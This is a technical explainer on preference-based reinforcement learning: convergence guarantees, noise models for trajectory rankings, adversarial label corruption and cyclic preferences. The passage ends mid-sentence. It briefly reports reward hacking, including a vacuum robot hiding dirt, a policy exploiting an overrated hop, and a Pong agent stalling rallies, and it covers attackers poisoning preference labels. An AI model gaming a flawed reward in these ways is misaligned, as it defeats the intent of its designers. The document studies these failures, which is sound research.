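# Convergence and noise robustness of reinforcement learning from noisy trajectory rankings

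## Learning a policy from ranked trajectories: the setting and what convergence means

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from judgements about which of several recorded behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step, and the function that supplies it is often difficult to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no more dirt, and can therefore earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Comparisons are easier to provide, since an expert who could neither program a good gait nor put a number on one can usually pick the better of two. However, the learner never observes the quantity it is supposed to maximise. Convergence can therefore refer to several different things,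 and a guarantee about one of them may be of little use for the others.

### The setting

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In the preference-based version, the learner receives only an expert's choices between trajectories, not the rewards. Because experts err, the model treats each choice as random, with some probability that the expert prefers trajectory A to trajectory B.

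Suppose a walking robot's episodes last three steps. While upright, it can take a short step, which carries it one metre and never fails, or a long step, which carries it two metres with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends in a fall. A fall gains no distance, and the robot then lies still until the episode ends. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one episode. Its return is the total reward, here the distance covered. The expert can judge the return by eye, but the learner does not receive it.

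A policy π is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions, and its quality J(π) is its average return. Always taking short steps gives an average return of 3 metres, and always taking long steps gives about 3.47. The best policy takes a short step first and then two long ones, which gives about 3.63, because an early fall wastes the remaining steps.

The policy class is the set of policies the learner can choose from. If the robot's controller has no step counter, it must apply the same rule at every step and can achieve at most 3.47 metres. A method that provably finds the best policy in that class still falls 0.16 metres short of the best policy overall, so a theorem about "the optimal policy" is hard to interpret without knowing the class.

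Suppose the expert ranks four recorded walks: three successful long steps (6 metres), three short steps (3), a short step followed by a fall (1), and an immediate fall (0). A ranking of K trajectories contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this one yields six preference labels. The labels are not independent, because they all come from one ranking of the same four walks. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies splitting rankings into pairs because OpenAI used this method to train the language model InstructGPT. Under the paper's model of the ranker, the estimate from split pairs converges, but it has a larger asymptotic variance than an estimate that uses each ranking whole.

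### Three routes from labels to a policy

The most common route is to fit a reward model to the labels and then optimise it as if it were the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the probability that the human prefers trajectory segment A to segment B at σ(R̂(A) − R̂(B)), where R̂ is the sum of predicted rewards along a segment and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. They simultaneously fit the reward model by maximising the probability of the observed labels, train a policy on its predictions with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ask the human to compare clips of the policy's behaviour.

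A more cautious learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced such an algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, which describes each trajectory by how often it visits each state–action pair. In every round, the algorithm draws two reward functions and two models of the environment from its current beliefs. It computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies, receives a label for which trajectory was better, and updates its beliefs. Where the labels still leave the reward uncertain, the draws and the resulting policies differ widely, so the learner explores without a separate exploration rule.

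An algorithm can also use the comparisons to update the policy directly, without a reward model. The algorithm in *SP3O* (2026) samples trajectories from a reference policy, cuts them into segments, and uses preferences between pairs of segments to estimate the difference in their returns. From these differences it estimates a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Older methods in this family compared whole policies by having an expert judge samples of their trajectories. Wirth and colleagues point out that this takes many labels, because a comparison between two policies cannot be reused for a third.

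Work on policy search from preferences began around 2011, when Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published an algorithm for it, although the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues also lists a 2010 method that used preferences between states. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) proposed a formal framework and a form of policy iteration that uses simulated trajectories to determine which actions to prefer. Most of these early methods relied on hand-made features and small test problems, where 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough. The 2017 survey put the methods into one framework but concluded that a satisfactory comparison was not yet possible, because every group had tested on its own variants of the problems. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with neural networks. With 700 human labels per task, they nearly matched ordinary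 reinforcement learning on simulated robots, though each human-labelled result came from a single run. Proofs came later than the experiments. In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

### Three claims called convergence

A convergence theorem may be about the reward estimate, the quality of the policy, or the policy's parameters. All three normally assume that the labels reflect an underlying return. If an expert prefers trajectory A to B, B to C, and C to A, no return is consistent with those preferences, and "best policy" needs a new definition.

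Reward convergence means that the estimated reward approaches the true reward R* as labels accumulate. It can hold only up to some ambiguity. Labels depend on differences in return, so adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between trajectories of equal length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) states when such ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and let g(R) be the policy one would compute from R. With unlimited data, the learner may end at any reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). The ambiguity does no harm if every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R*).

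Suppose the learner gives the robot a reward of 1 for a short step and 1.1, instead of 2, for a successful long step. The four walks then score 3.3, 3, 1 and 0, which matches the expert's order, so this wrong reward fits all six labels. But the best policy under this reward takes only short steps, which covers 3 metres instead of the achievable 3.63. More labels would rule this reward out. The learner does not need to find the exact value of 2, because any reward for a successful long step between about 1.78 and 2.37 leads to the best policy.

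There is a simple condition under which a good reward estimate does guarantee a good policy. Suppose that the estimated reward gives the expected return of every policy correctly to within η, and that the optimiser finds the exact best policy for that estimate. The estimate can then overstate the chosen policy by at most η and understate the truly best one by at most η, so the loss is at most 2η. What this asks for is accuracy across all policies, including those whose behaviour is rare in the data, and the usual theorems about reward estimation provide something weaker. Zhu and colleagues assume a reward that is linear in d known features, with parameters θ*, and labels that follow the logistic curve. From n labels the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

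‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The matrix Σ is built from the feature differences between compared items, so the norm gives almost no weight to directions in which those items rarely differed.

An optimiser can move in exactly those directions. Suppose the robot can also hop, a single recorded walk contains a hop, and the expert happened to favour that walk. The estimated reward for hopping may be far too high while the weighted error stays small, and the optimised policy then hops. Zhu and colleagues prove that more data need not fix this kind of failure. They construct problems where the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, although the reward estimate converges in the sense above. Their remedy is pessimism, which penalises actions that the data represent poorly. Under a condition on the data's coverage,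 the loss then shrinks at the same √((d + log(1/δ))/n) rate.

*PAWS* (2026) aims to address a related mismatch between the distribution on which the learner fits the preferences and the one on which it optimises the policy. It therefore updates the policy on whole trajectory segments, the units that the expert compared, without estimating rewards for single steps.

Policy convergence means that the learned policy's performance approaches that of the best policy. The usual measure is the suboptimality gap J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the best policy or a named target policy and π̂ is the learned policy. Policy convergence does not require the reward estimate to be right, as the range from 1.78 to 2.37 shows. The 2017 robot experiments give some support for this, since policies trained on 1,400 error-free synthetic labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano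 and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was easier to optimise because it gave credit to behaviour that usually came before high reward.

Regret is the sum of the gap over all episodes played during learning. Novoseller and colleagues count both trajectories in each comparison, so a learner that keeps testing its best policy against a poor one adds the poor policy's gap to its regret every time. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap goes to zero. This average is also the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from those played, but the last policy played may still be bad. A small final gap doesn't bound the regret either, because the learner may have played many poor policies before finding a good one. Some theorems instead state how many comparisons and environment steps suffice to find a policy within ε of the best. *Advances in Preference-based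 Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists these results separately, as finite-sample guarantees.

In Dueling Posterior Sampling, reward convergence carries over to the policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a preference probability that is linear in the difference in return. If the learner neglected some state–action pair, its posterior over that pair's reward would stay wide, so it would eventually sample a high reward for the pair and visit it. Every pair therefore keeps receiving visits, the sampled rewards approach the true ones with probability 1 − δ, and the probability of playing the best policy tends to one. The step that fails in the counterexample with fixed data succeeds here because the learner collects its own data.

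Stationarity means that the gradient of the objective with respect to the policy's parameters goes to zero, so no small change to them brings a noticeable improvement. Methods that adjust a neural network step by step often guarantee only this. For the robot without a step counter, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of a long step, where θ is the only parameter to train. At p = 0.01 the robot walks 3.01 metres on average, while the best policy in its class averages 3.47. The gradient with respect to θ is only about 0.007 at that point, so training would count as converged under a loose enough threshold.

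The converse holds when the objective's gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The squared length of the gradient is then at most 2L times the gap to the best value in the class, so if the gap goes to zero, the gradient does too. Stationarity also doesn't show that the reward was right. If training runs on a reward model, the policy reaches a stationary point of the model's objective, and the true return may still be easy to improve.

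### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the learner influences which trajectories the expert compares, usually by running its current policies and submitting the results. In offline learning, it receives a fixed set of ranked trajectories and can't add to it. This affects whether errors in the reward estimate get corrected. If the estimate overrates a hop, a policy that exploits the error will hop often. Online, the expert ranks those trajectories low and the estimate comes down. Offline, the expert never ranks them, so they can't correct the estimate.

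Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training the reward model only on labels gathered at the start, and the agent performed poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that, in general, human feedback has to be interleaved with training. Zhu and colleagues later showed, though, that a fixed dataset can be enough with pessimism and adequate coverage. Offline guarantees therefore depend on a coverage assumption, while online guarantees depend on how the learner explores.

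Choosing good comparisons is also hard. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Online methods also differ in what they try to minimize. Some assume that a simulator can be run freely and count only the expert's labels, while Novoseller and colleagues give each run of the robot the same weight as the label that follows it. The word "offline" can mislead, because Abdelkareem and colleagues apply it to algorithms that train on stored experience, including some that keep asking the expert new questions throughout training.

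## How rankings go wrong: models of the ranker's errors

A guarantee about learning from rankings holds only for the errors that its noise model allows. In some models, the ranker mainly confuses trajectories of nearly equal return. In others, the ranker is as likely to misjudge an obvious comparison as a close one. In still others, an attacker chooses which labels to change.

### Errors that depend on the gap in return

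Theorists usually describe the ranker with a link function. Let G(A) be the return of trajectory A and c the temperature. The probability that the ranker prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ((G(A) − G(B))/c),

where σ is increasing and σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so a tie is a coin toss. Three link functions are common:

- Logistic (the Bradley–Terry model): σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
- Probit (the Thurstone model): σ(x) = Φ(x), the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
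- Linear: σ(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x between −1 and 1, which requires c to be at least as large as the largest possible gap.

The logistic and probit links both follow from assuming that the ranker perceives each trajectory's return with a random error and prefers the one with the higher perceived return. Normally distributed errors give the probit link, and errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards large values, give the logistic link. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains the logistic model through games, where a player's ability is fixed and the result of each game is random. Applied to trajectories, this means the ranker has one fixed scale of value and errs only by reading it imprecisely.

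As c approaches zero the ranker stops making mistakes, and as c grows the labels approach coin tosses. Many papers use β = 1/c instead and call it the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two justifications for the logistic form: it is the maximum-entropy distribution that matches certain constraints from observed behaviour, and it describes people who must spend energy to find out which option is better. Labels alone do not determine both c and the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so theorists often set c to 1.

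For whole rankings, the matching model is Plackett–Luce. The ranker picks the best of K trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ … ≻ τ_K) = ∏ₖ e^(G(τₖ)/c) / (e^(G(τₖ)/c) + … + e^(G(τ_K)/c)), for k from 1 to K − 1.

For the robot's four walks of 6, 3, 1 and 0 metres and c = 1, the correct ranking has probability 0.944 × 0.844 × 0.731 ≈ 0.58. Under this model, one trajectory is ranked above another with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The model assumes that the odds between two trajectories do not depend on what else is on the list, which may not hold for a person who judges each clip by contrast with the others.

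### Errors that ignore the gap

People also press the wrong button. Suppose the ranker forms a judgement according to σ and then reverses it with probability f. The label favours A if the ranker judged A better and did not flip, or judged B better and did:

(1 − f)σ + f(1 − σ) = f + (1 − 2f)σ.

The result always lies between f and 1 − f. If f is below 1/2, the result exceeds 1/2 exactly when σ does, so a majority vote over many repeated labels still picks the better trajectory. Christiano and colleagues included such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so this is the formula with f = 0.05. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of error that does not vanish when one clip is far better.

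The table compares the models by the probability that the ranker picks the better trajectory.

| Model | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, c = 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Probit, c = 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |
| Linear, c = 6 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Logistic, c = 1, with 10% flips | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| No errors except 10% flips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With these temperatures the logistic and probit curves nearly coincide at small gaps, but at a gap of 6 the logistic ranker errs about twelve times as often as the probit ranker. Data on close pairs therefore provide little evidence about which curve is right, although the choice strongly affects how a learner should treat a surprising label on an obvious pair.

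### Errors that carry information and errors that only distort

If a ranker errs more often when two trajectories have similar returns, its error rate on a pair shows how close their returns are. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments, made by a ranker whose errors follow a logistic model with a known temperature, determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free comparisons are less informative because they reveal only the order of the returns.

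*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where error-free rankings can't identify the best policy. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins r or loses 10 with equal probability, so gambling is best only if r is above 10. A ranker who never errs puts the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss for every positive r, so no number of these rankings can show whether to gamble.

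Under the logistic model with a known temperature of c = 10, the ranker prefers the win to the safe outcome 71% of the time if r = 9 and 75% if r = 11. Distinguishing the two cases with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,400 labels of this pair. With c = 1, he errs once in 8,100 comparisons if r = 9 and once in 59,900 if r = 11, and the same test takes about 50,000 labels. Too much noise also makes the cases hard to distinguish, and at c = 1,000 the test takes about eleven million labels. The curvature constant κ, which appears in many theorems, captures the difficulty with very reliable rankers. At a gap of 9, 1/σ′ is about 4.9 when c = 10 and about 8,100 when c = 1.

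A ranker who errs only by flipping is right with probability 1 − f whatever the size of the gap, so the labels again reveal only the order. When flips come on top of logistic errors, the learner can recover σ by subtracting f from the preference probability and dividing by 1 − 2f, but only if it knows f. In principle, the learner can detect flips from the labels alone. Suppose the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1. Under the logistic model with c = 1, a ranker prefers A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, and A to C 88% of the time. With 10% flips, the first two figures fall to 68.5% and the third to 80.5%. A logistic model fitted to the first two would predict 82.5% for the third. Detecting a discrepancy of that size takes thousands of labels.

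Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call reliance on structured errors an undesirable crutch. Their criticism seems right in practice, because a method that infers the size of a gap from error rates will get it wrong whenever the ranker errs for another reason.

### Scripted rankers

Human labels are slow to collect, so experimenters usually generate labels from a known reward and add errors to them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around this idea. For two segments of H steps, the simulated teacher works through four rules:

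1. Skip: if both returns are below a threshold δ_skip, discard the pair.
2. Equal: if |G(A) − G(B)| < δ_equal, label the two segments as equally good.
3. Choose: otherwise prefer A with probability σ(β(G_γ(A) − G_γ(B))), where σ is logistic and G_γ = Σₜ γ^(H−t) rₜ gives earlier rewards less weight if γ is below 1.
4. Mistake: reverse the choice with probability f.

Each named teacher changes one setting of an error-free teacher. The mistake teacher has f = 0.1, which models accidental wrong choices. The myopic teacher has γ = 0.9, which models a ranker who remembers mostly the end of the clip. The stochastic teacher has β = 1, which models general imprecision. The skip and equal teachers have positive thresholds, which model a ranker who refuses to choose between two failures and one who can notice a tie, respectively.

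The equal teacher doesn't really make errors. Its "equal" label shows that the gap is smaller than δ_equal, which an error-free choice between A and B would not reveal. The myopic teacher is also deterministic, but it ranks by a different reward. With γ = 0.5, it would prefer a walk in which the robot takes three short steps (1.75 after weighting) to one with two long steps and a fall (1.5), although the second walk covers 4 metres and the first only 3. It gives the same answer every time, so repeated labels cannot average this error away.

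Real people presumably combine several of these faults. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users, each with a random β between 0.1 and 10, a γ between 0.98 and 1 and a flip probability of up to 0.2. These ranges were chosen to bring error rates close to those measured in people. Robustness studies more often use the mistake teacher alone. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues chose it for *RIME* (2024) because it had done the most damage in earlier tests, and they expected a method that handles a hard case to adapt easily to simpler ones. That argument fails if other kinds of error are harder to detect.

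### Errors that depend on what the trajectories look like

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant f with a function N(A, B) of the two trajectories, so that the label favours A with probability σ(1 − N) + (1 − σ)N. They define several versions of N:

- Similarity noise: N = min(1, 1/‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²), where φ lists the trajectory's features. Another version measures the distance between compressed encodings that a neural network has learned.
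- Feature-magnitude noise: N = σ(β·log(1 + |Δ|)·sign(Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two trajectories in the average size of chosen features, such as the torques on a robot's joints. (The printed formula has a sine, but the accompanying text describes a sign.)
- Margin noise: N = 1 if |Ĝ(A) − Ĝ(B)| < t and N = 0 otherwise, where Ĝ is the return under the learner's current reward model. The threshold t sets the share of labels to reverse.
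- Hybrid noise: each pair gets the score α·s_f + (1 − α)·s_u, where s_f measures similarity or feature magnitude, s_u measures the reward model's uncertainty, and α lies between 0 and 1. The noise targets pairs with high scores.

The motivation is sensible, since people do struggle with clips that look alike, but the formulas are doubtful as descriptions of people. Someone who can't tell two clips apart guesses, and is wrong half the time. The similarity formula makes N larger than 1/2 once the squared distance falls below 2, and equal to 1 once it falls below 1. A ranker would have to know the right answer to be wrong that reliably. Margin noise has the same problem, and it also depends on the learner's reward model, which the ranker never sees. Margin noise is better understood as a stress test that places errors where the learner is least certain.

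The feature-magnitude formula conflicts with the paper's assumption that N(A, B) = N(B, A). Swapping the two trajectories changes the sign of Δ and turns N into 1 − N, so the flip rate depends on which trajectory comes first and averages one half over the two orders. The formula alone therefore can't produce the 10% to 40% flip rates that Li and colleagues used in their experiments.

The idea that errors cluster on similar pairs has better support when the ranker is a model. Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to label pairs of images, and found that most mistakes were on images that looked alike. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs and the policy still learned, but training failed when labels were flipped at the same rate evenly across pairs.

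### Corruption by an attacker

The models so far give each error a probability. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, limit only the number of errors. They start with N records, each containing two trajectories and a label drawn from a logistic ranker. An attacker inspects all the records and replaces up to εN of them with anything, so it can reverse labels, alter trajectories, or both. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but their attacker is stronger than the classical version of that model allows, because there the bad records come from a fixed distribution chosen without seeing the clean data.

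This definition covers most of the others. In a large dataset, flips with probability f affect about fN labels, so a guarantee for ε slightly above f applies to them. The definition also covers margin noise, because that noise reverses a chosen share of the labels. However, the learner must handle the worst placement of the errors. If only one recorded walk contains a hop, an attacker who changes the few labels that involve this walk controls the estimated reward for hopping, even when ε is tiny.

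### One mistake in a ranking

Most analyses treat the pairs from a ranking as separate judgements. A ranking of 10 trajectories contains 45 pairs. If the ranker swaps two neighbours, one of the 45 labels is wrong. If the ranker puts the best trajectory last, nine labels are wrong, all involving that trajectory. Moving one trajectory by k places reverses k labels. In a ranking of 10, a random trajectory moved to a random other place shifts by 3.7 places on average. The same number of ranking mistakes can therefore produce a corruption level ε of 2% or of 20%.

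Models that treat pairs as independent make it practically impossible for a ranker to put the best of ten trajectories last. If the returns are 1, 2, …, 10 and c = 1, the probability that all nine logistic judgements about the best trajectory are wrong is about 2 × 10^(−20). If the ranker is otherwise perfect but each judgement is flipped independently with probability 10%, it is 10^(−9). Yet a person can produce this ranking with a single mistake, such as reading the scale upside down for one clip or filing the clip under the wrong number. Plackett–Luce models the ranking as a whole, but it also gives this outcome a probability of about 10^(−20), because the ranker would have to pass over the best trajectory nine times in a row.

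The labels depend on each other even when the ranker makes no such slip. Suppose three trajectories have equal returns. Independent labels would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but a ranking never does. In a random ranking, learning that A beat B raises the probability that A beat C from 1/2 to 2/3. If someone puts ten trajectories in random order, the number of wrong labels has a mean of 22.5, the same as for 45 independent coin tosses, but its standard deviation is 5.6 instead of 3.4.

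Error bars computed as if the 45 labels were independent are therefore too narrow, even when the estimate from the split pairs converges. Independence is more plausible when each label comes from a new pair of clips, although one person's habits can still make the labels correlated.

The dependence can also be useful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of annotator in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three items, not just pairwise labels. Suppose half of the annotators rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all annotators chose at random. But the full rankings contain only two orders, whereas random rankings would include all six.

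### How well the models describe people

The most direct evidence comes from Knox and colleagues, who tested what people compare when they judge two segments. Their subjects judged three-step clips of a delivery van on a grid, after training that expressed the rewards as money. The usual model says that people compare returns. The alternative compares how far each segment falls short of optimal play:

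P(A ≻ B) = σ(D(B) − D(A)), with D(A) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best after taking action a there. Knox and colleagues call D regret, which is a different quantity from the regret that accumulates over episodes of learning. They illustrate the contrast with a car that speeds towards a wall and one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, because the crash has not happened yet, and most people would prefer the second. If transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the two models agree.

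On 1,812 human comparisons, the shortfall model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is consistent, but the fit is still loose, since the shortfall model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 0.56. The two models disagree on many of the pairs tested, so these figures may not hold for ordinary pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the return model remains appealing because it is simpler to use and much research builds on it.

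Knox and colleagues also tried Christiano and colleagues' adjustment, which assumes a constant rate of random answers, and found that it did not improve the fit. This is weak evidence against flips because they had already removed 93 of their 143 subjects, 58 for failing a comprehension test and 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The second rule excludes the kind of gross error that a constant flip rate describes.

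Comparisons with scripted rankers suggest that human labels are not just scripted labels with noise added. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the baseline methods did better with scripted labels than with human labels on some easy tasks. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted labels. If people differed from the script only by random errors, scripted labels should rarely give worse results.

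Other criticism concerns the use of a single temperature. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some questions are harder to evaluate than others, so using one Bradley–Terry scale for all of them is like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β where cognitive biases probably distort the judgement. This reduces the influence of suspect labels, but it can't describe the bias itself. In the model, a ranker with any β above zero chooses the better option more than half the time, whereas a person with a strong bias may nearly always choose the worse one.

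The objection that affects the most theory is that people's preferences can form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* traces these cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites evidence of intransitive choice going back to Tversky's work in 1969. Both discuss language models, whose answers people judge on many attributes at once, and cycles may be rarer when the task is to walk as far as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. A ranker with cyclic preferences may answer every question carefully and give the same answer each time. Adjusting c or f doesn't help, because both describe errors around a return, and no return fits cyclic preferences.

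## Whether a best policy exists when rankings are inconsistent

If a ranker's preferences are cyclic, no return function fits them, so the learner has no return to maximise. Cycles can also appear between policies even when the ranker compares trajectories by their return and never makes a mistake. This is because a policy with random outcomes can produce a different trajectory each time, and each label compares only one trajectory from each policy.

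### Accurate comparisons that form a cycle

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, start with two policies. A risky policy earns a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and a safe policy always earns 0.01. The risky policy has ten times the expected return, 0.1 against 0.01, but a ranker who always picks the higher return prefers it in only 10% of comparisons. Each comparison counts as one label whether the risky policy loses by 0.01 or wins by 0.99, so the win rate doesn't reflect the size of the difference, while the expected return does.

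With three policies, the same effect produces a cycle. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, the policies start in the same state and differ only in their first action:

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (probability 0.2) or 0.01 (0.8) | 0.208 | B, in 80% of comparisons |
| B | 0.02 always | 0.02 | C, in 60% |
| C | 0.5 (probability 0.6) or 0 (0.4) | 0.30 | A, in 52% |

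A beats C whenever it earns 1 (20% of the time) and whenever it earns 0.01 while C earns nothing (0.8 × 0.4 = 32%), for a total of 52%. None of the three policies is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in more than half of comparisons. Policy C still has the highest expected return, but a learner that looks for a policy that beats all the others will not find one.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of three policies whose pairwise preferences form a cycle. The policies draw their outcomes uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, so comparing expected returns doesn't identify a best policy either.

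### How noise changes the winner

If the ranker errs according to the logistic model, the risky policy beats the safe one with probability

0.1·σ(0.99/c) + 0.9·σ(−0.01/c).

At temperature c = 1 this is about 52%, so the ranker's errors put the better policy ahead. At c = 0.01 it is about 34%, and the better policy loses again. The order of the two policies switches near c = 0.045.

When c is large compared with the gaps in return, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so the probability of winning is about 1/2 + gap/(4c). The average of a linear function depends only on the average gap, so the win rate follows the expected return. When c is small, the curve flattens out, and a gap of 0.99 counts hardly more than a gap of 0.1. At c = 1, the curve is straight enough that the three-policy cycle disappears. Policy C then beats A 52% of the time and B 57% of the time,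 and A beats B 54% of the time, which matches the order of their expected returns.

However, a high temperature brings the win rates close to 50%. At c = 1, a majority vote needs about 1,600 comparisons to identify the better of the risky and the safe policy with 95% reliability. A high temperature also doesn't completely remove the disagreement between win rates and returns. At c = 1, a policy that always earns 0.099 beats the risky one in 50.1% of comparisons, although its return is slightly lower. Such mistakes are small here, because only constant policies that earn between about 0.094 and 0.1 can beat the risky policy despite a lower return.

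### Why accurate labels hide the size of a return

Error-free labels reveal only the order of the returns, as in the gamble that Knox and colleagues describe, so any increasing transformation of the returns leaves the labels unchanged but may change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments never determine the scale of the reward for a single step. In some environments, the comparisons are consistent with every transformation of the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

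Knowing the noise model removes this ambiguity, but only if the model is correct. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) constructs a case where the learner knows every preference probability exactly and still can't tell which policy is best. The ranker prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. A logistic link fits these probabilities if the outcomes are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A piecewise-linear link fits them equally well with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

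Now let the agent choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on a choice of link that the data can't settle. (The paper prints the two probabilities of the gamble the other way round, which would make the certain outcome best under both links.)

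### Assumptions that restore a unique winner

Xu and colleagues therefore place their assumptions on comparisons between policies. Let V(π) be the expected return of policy π from a given state, and let φ(π₁, π₂) be its win margin over another policy, that is, the probability that a trajectory from π₁ beats one from π₂, minus 1/2. They state three properties, which should hold from every state:

- Proportional margin: if V(π₁) > V(π₂), then φ(π₁, π₂) ≥ C₀·(V(π₁) − V(π₂)) for some constant C₀ > 0.
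- Strong stochastic transitivity: if V(π₁) > V(π₂) > V(π₃), then φ(π₁, π₃) is at least as large as both φ(π₁, π₂) and φ(π₂, π₃).
- Stochastic triangle inequality: for the same three policies, φ(π₁, π₃) ≤ φ(π₁, π₂) + φ(π₂, π₃).

The proportional margin alone makes the policy with the highest expected return a Condorcet winner, unless several policies tie for the highest. If a policy loses to the best one by a margin of at most m, its expected return is at most m/C₀ lower. The transitivity and triangle conditions matter only for some of the algorithms that use the comparisons, which a later section describes.

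A linear link satisfies all three properties, because averaging it over the outcomes of both policies gives φ(π₁, π₂) = (V(π₁) − V(π₂))/(2c). Xu and colleagues also prove that the properties hold when each policy deterministically produces a single trajectory and the ranker's error rate is the same for every pair. The logistic and probit links also satisfy them when trajectories are deterministic, because the win margin increases with the gap in return, but at a decreasing rate.

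| Ranker's errors on trajectories | Certain outcomes | Random outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | all three hold | can fail |
| Flips at a constant rate below 1/2 | all three hold | can fail |
| Linear link | all three hold | all three hold |
| Logistic or probit link | all three hold | can fail |

Xu and colleagues also write that the proportional margin holds under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. This is correct if the ranker compares the expected returns of whole policies. If the ranker compares single trajectories, the win rate of 34% at c = 0.01 is a counterexample. Only a linear link makes win rates and expected returns agree for all random policies. With any curved link, some rare large gain and frequent small loss balance in expected return but not in win rate.

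Adding flips at a constant rate f to any of these models multiplies every win margin by 1 − 2f. The margins keep their signs and order, so the three properties still hold and only C₀ shrinks. Careless errors at a constant rate therefore can't create or remove a cycle between policies.

### Preferences between distributions of trajectories

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, do without a reward function. They suppose that the ranker can compare whole distributions of trajectories, such as everything a policy might do with the probability of each possibility. In a setting with finitely many actions, observations and steps, two conditions on the ranker are enough for an optimal policy to exist:

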